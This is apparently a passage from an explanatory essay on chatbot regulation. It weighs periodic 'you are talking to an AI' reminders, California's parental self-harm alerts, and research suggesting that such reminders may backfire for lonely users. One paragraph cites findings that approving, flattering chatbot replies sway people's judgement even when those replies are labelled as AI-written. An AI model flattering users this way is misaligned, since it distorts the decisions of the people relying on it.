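| Every three hours for adults, every hour for minors | Connecticut, Washington |

In September 2026, California added a duty to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). A teenager who confided in a chatbot because it wouldn't tell anyone may feel betrayed by the alert. That harm is worth accepting when the alternative could be a death, but telling teenagers about the rule in advance would make the alert feel less like a betrayal.

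The case for reminding people that a chatbot isn't human is less clear. Two public health and media researchers, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, argue against routine reminders in an opinion paper summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They point out that people in relationships with chatbots already know the chatbot isn't human and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human, and confiding makes people feel closer to it. A reminder meant to weaken the attachment could therefore strengthen it.

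Reminding users that a chatbot isn't a person could also hurt them. Some users get comfort from a chatbot and are already sad that it isn't a person. If someone has just written that she has nobody to talk to, a reminder that she is talking to a machine may seem to confirm it. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that in extreme cases a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts, and mention a young person who had written of wanting to join a chatbot in its own reality. A single tragic case can't show that reminders cause such thoughts, and the paper reports no trial of reminders. Its more modest claim, that a reminder's effect depends on what the conversation is about, is easier to accept.

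Supporters of reminders argue, among other things, that some users don't know they are talking to an AI. Researchers quoted in UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) agree, and think that reminders inside the chat could help. This is a good reason to inform people who are mistaken, as California's rule for adults does, but a weaker reason to interrupt everyone else. An adult who has spent months customising her chatbot might find the notice as patronising as any other help she didn't need.

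Oduro (2026) offers a different reply in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, written on behalf of the research group Data & Society. The group's researchers also found that users weren't confused about what chatbots are, and Oduro agrees that telling people a chatbot is a machine isn't the most effective protection. She wants regular reminders to describe a chatbot's limitations, its risks to mental health and the signs of dependence, which users may not know. She also wants restrictions on designs that encourage dependence. But she would require these notices during emotionally heavy exchanges, when Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think an interruption is most likely to hurt. A warning about dependence might be even harder to read then than a reminder that the chatbot is a machine.

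The results on flattery give the sceptics some support. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but an approving reply affected their judgement just as much. If a label doesn't weaken a chatbot's influence over one dispute, a periodic notice that the chatbot is an AI may not weaken its influence over a lonely user. A reminder to take a break has a different purpose and could work even if it told the user nothing new. California's notice for minors combines both messages, so a study of the whole notice wouldn't show which part had helped or hurt.

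The three-hour interval also determines who sees the notice. Somebody who chats for twenty minutes a day never will. Those who do will mostly be the heaviest users, including both the people most at risk of dependence and the people most likely to be alone. A simple timer could interrupt one of them in the middle of a confession. But California's law requires the notice "at least every three hours", so a company can send it earlier, while the conversation is still casual.
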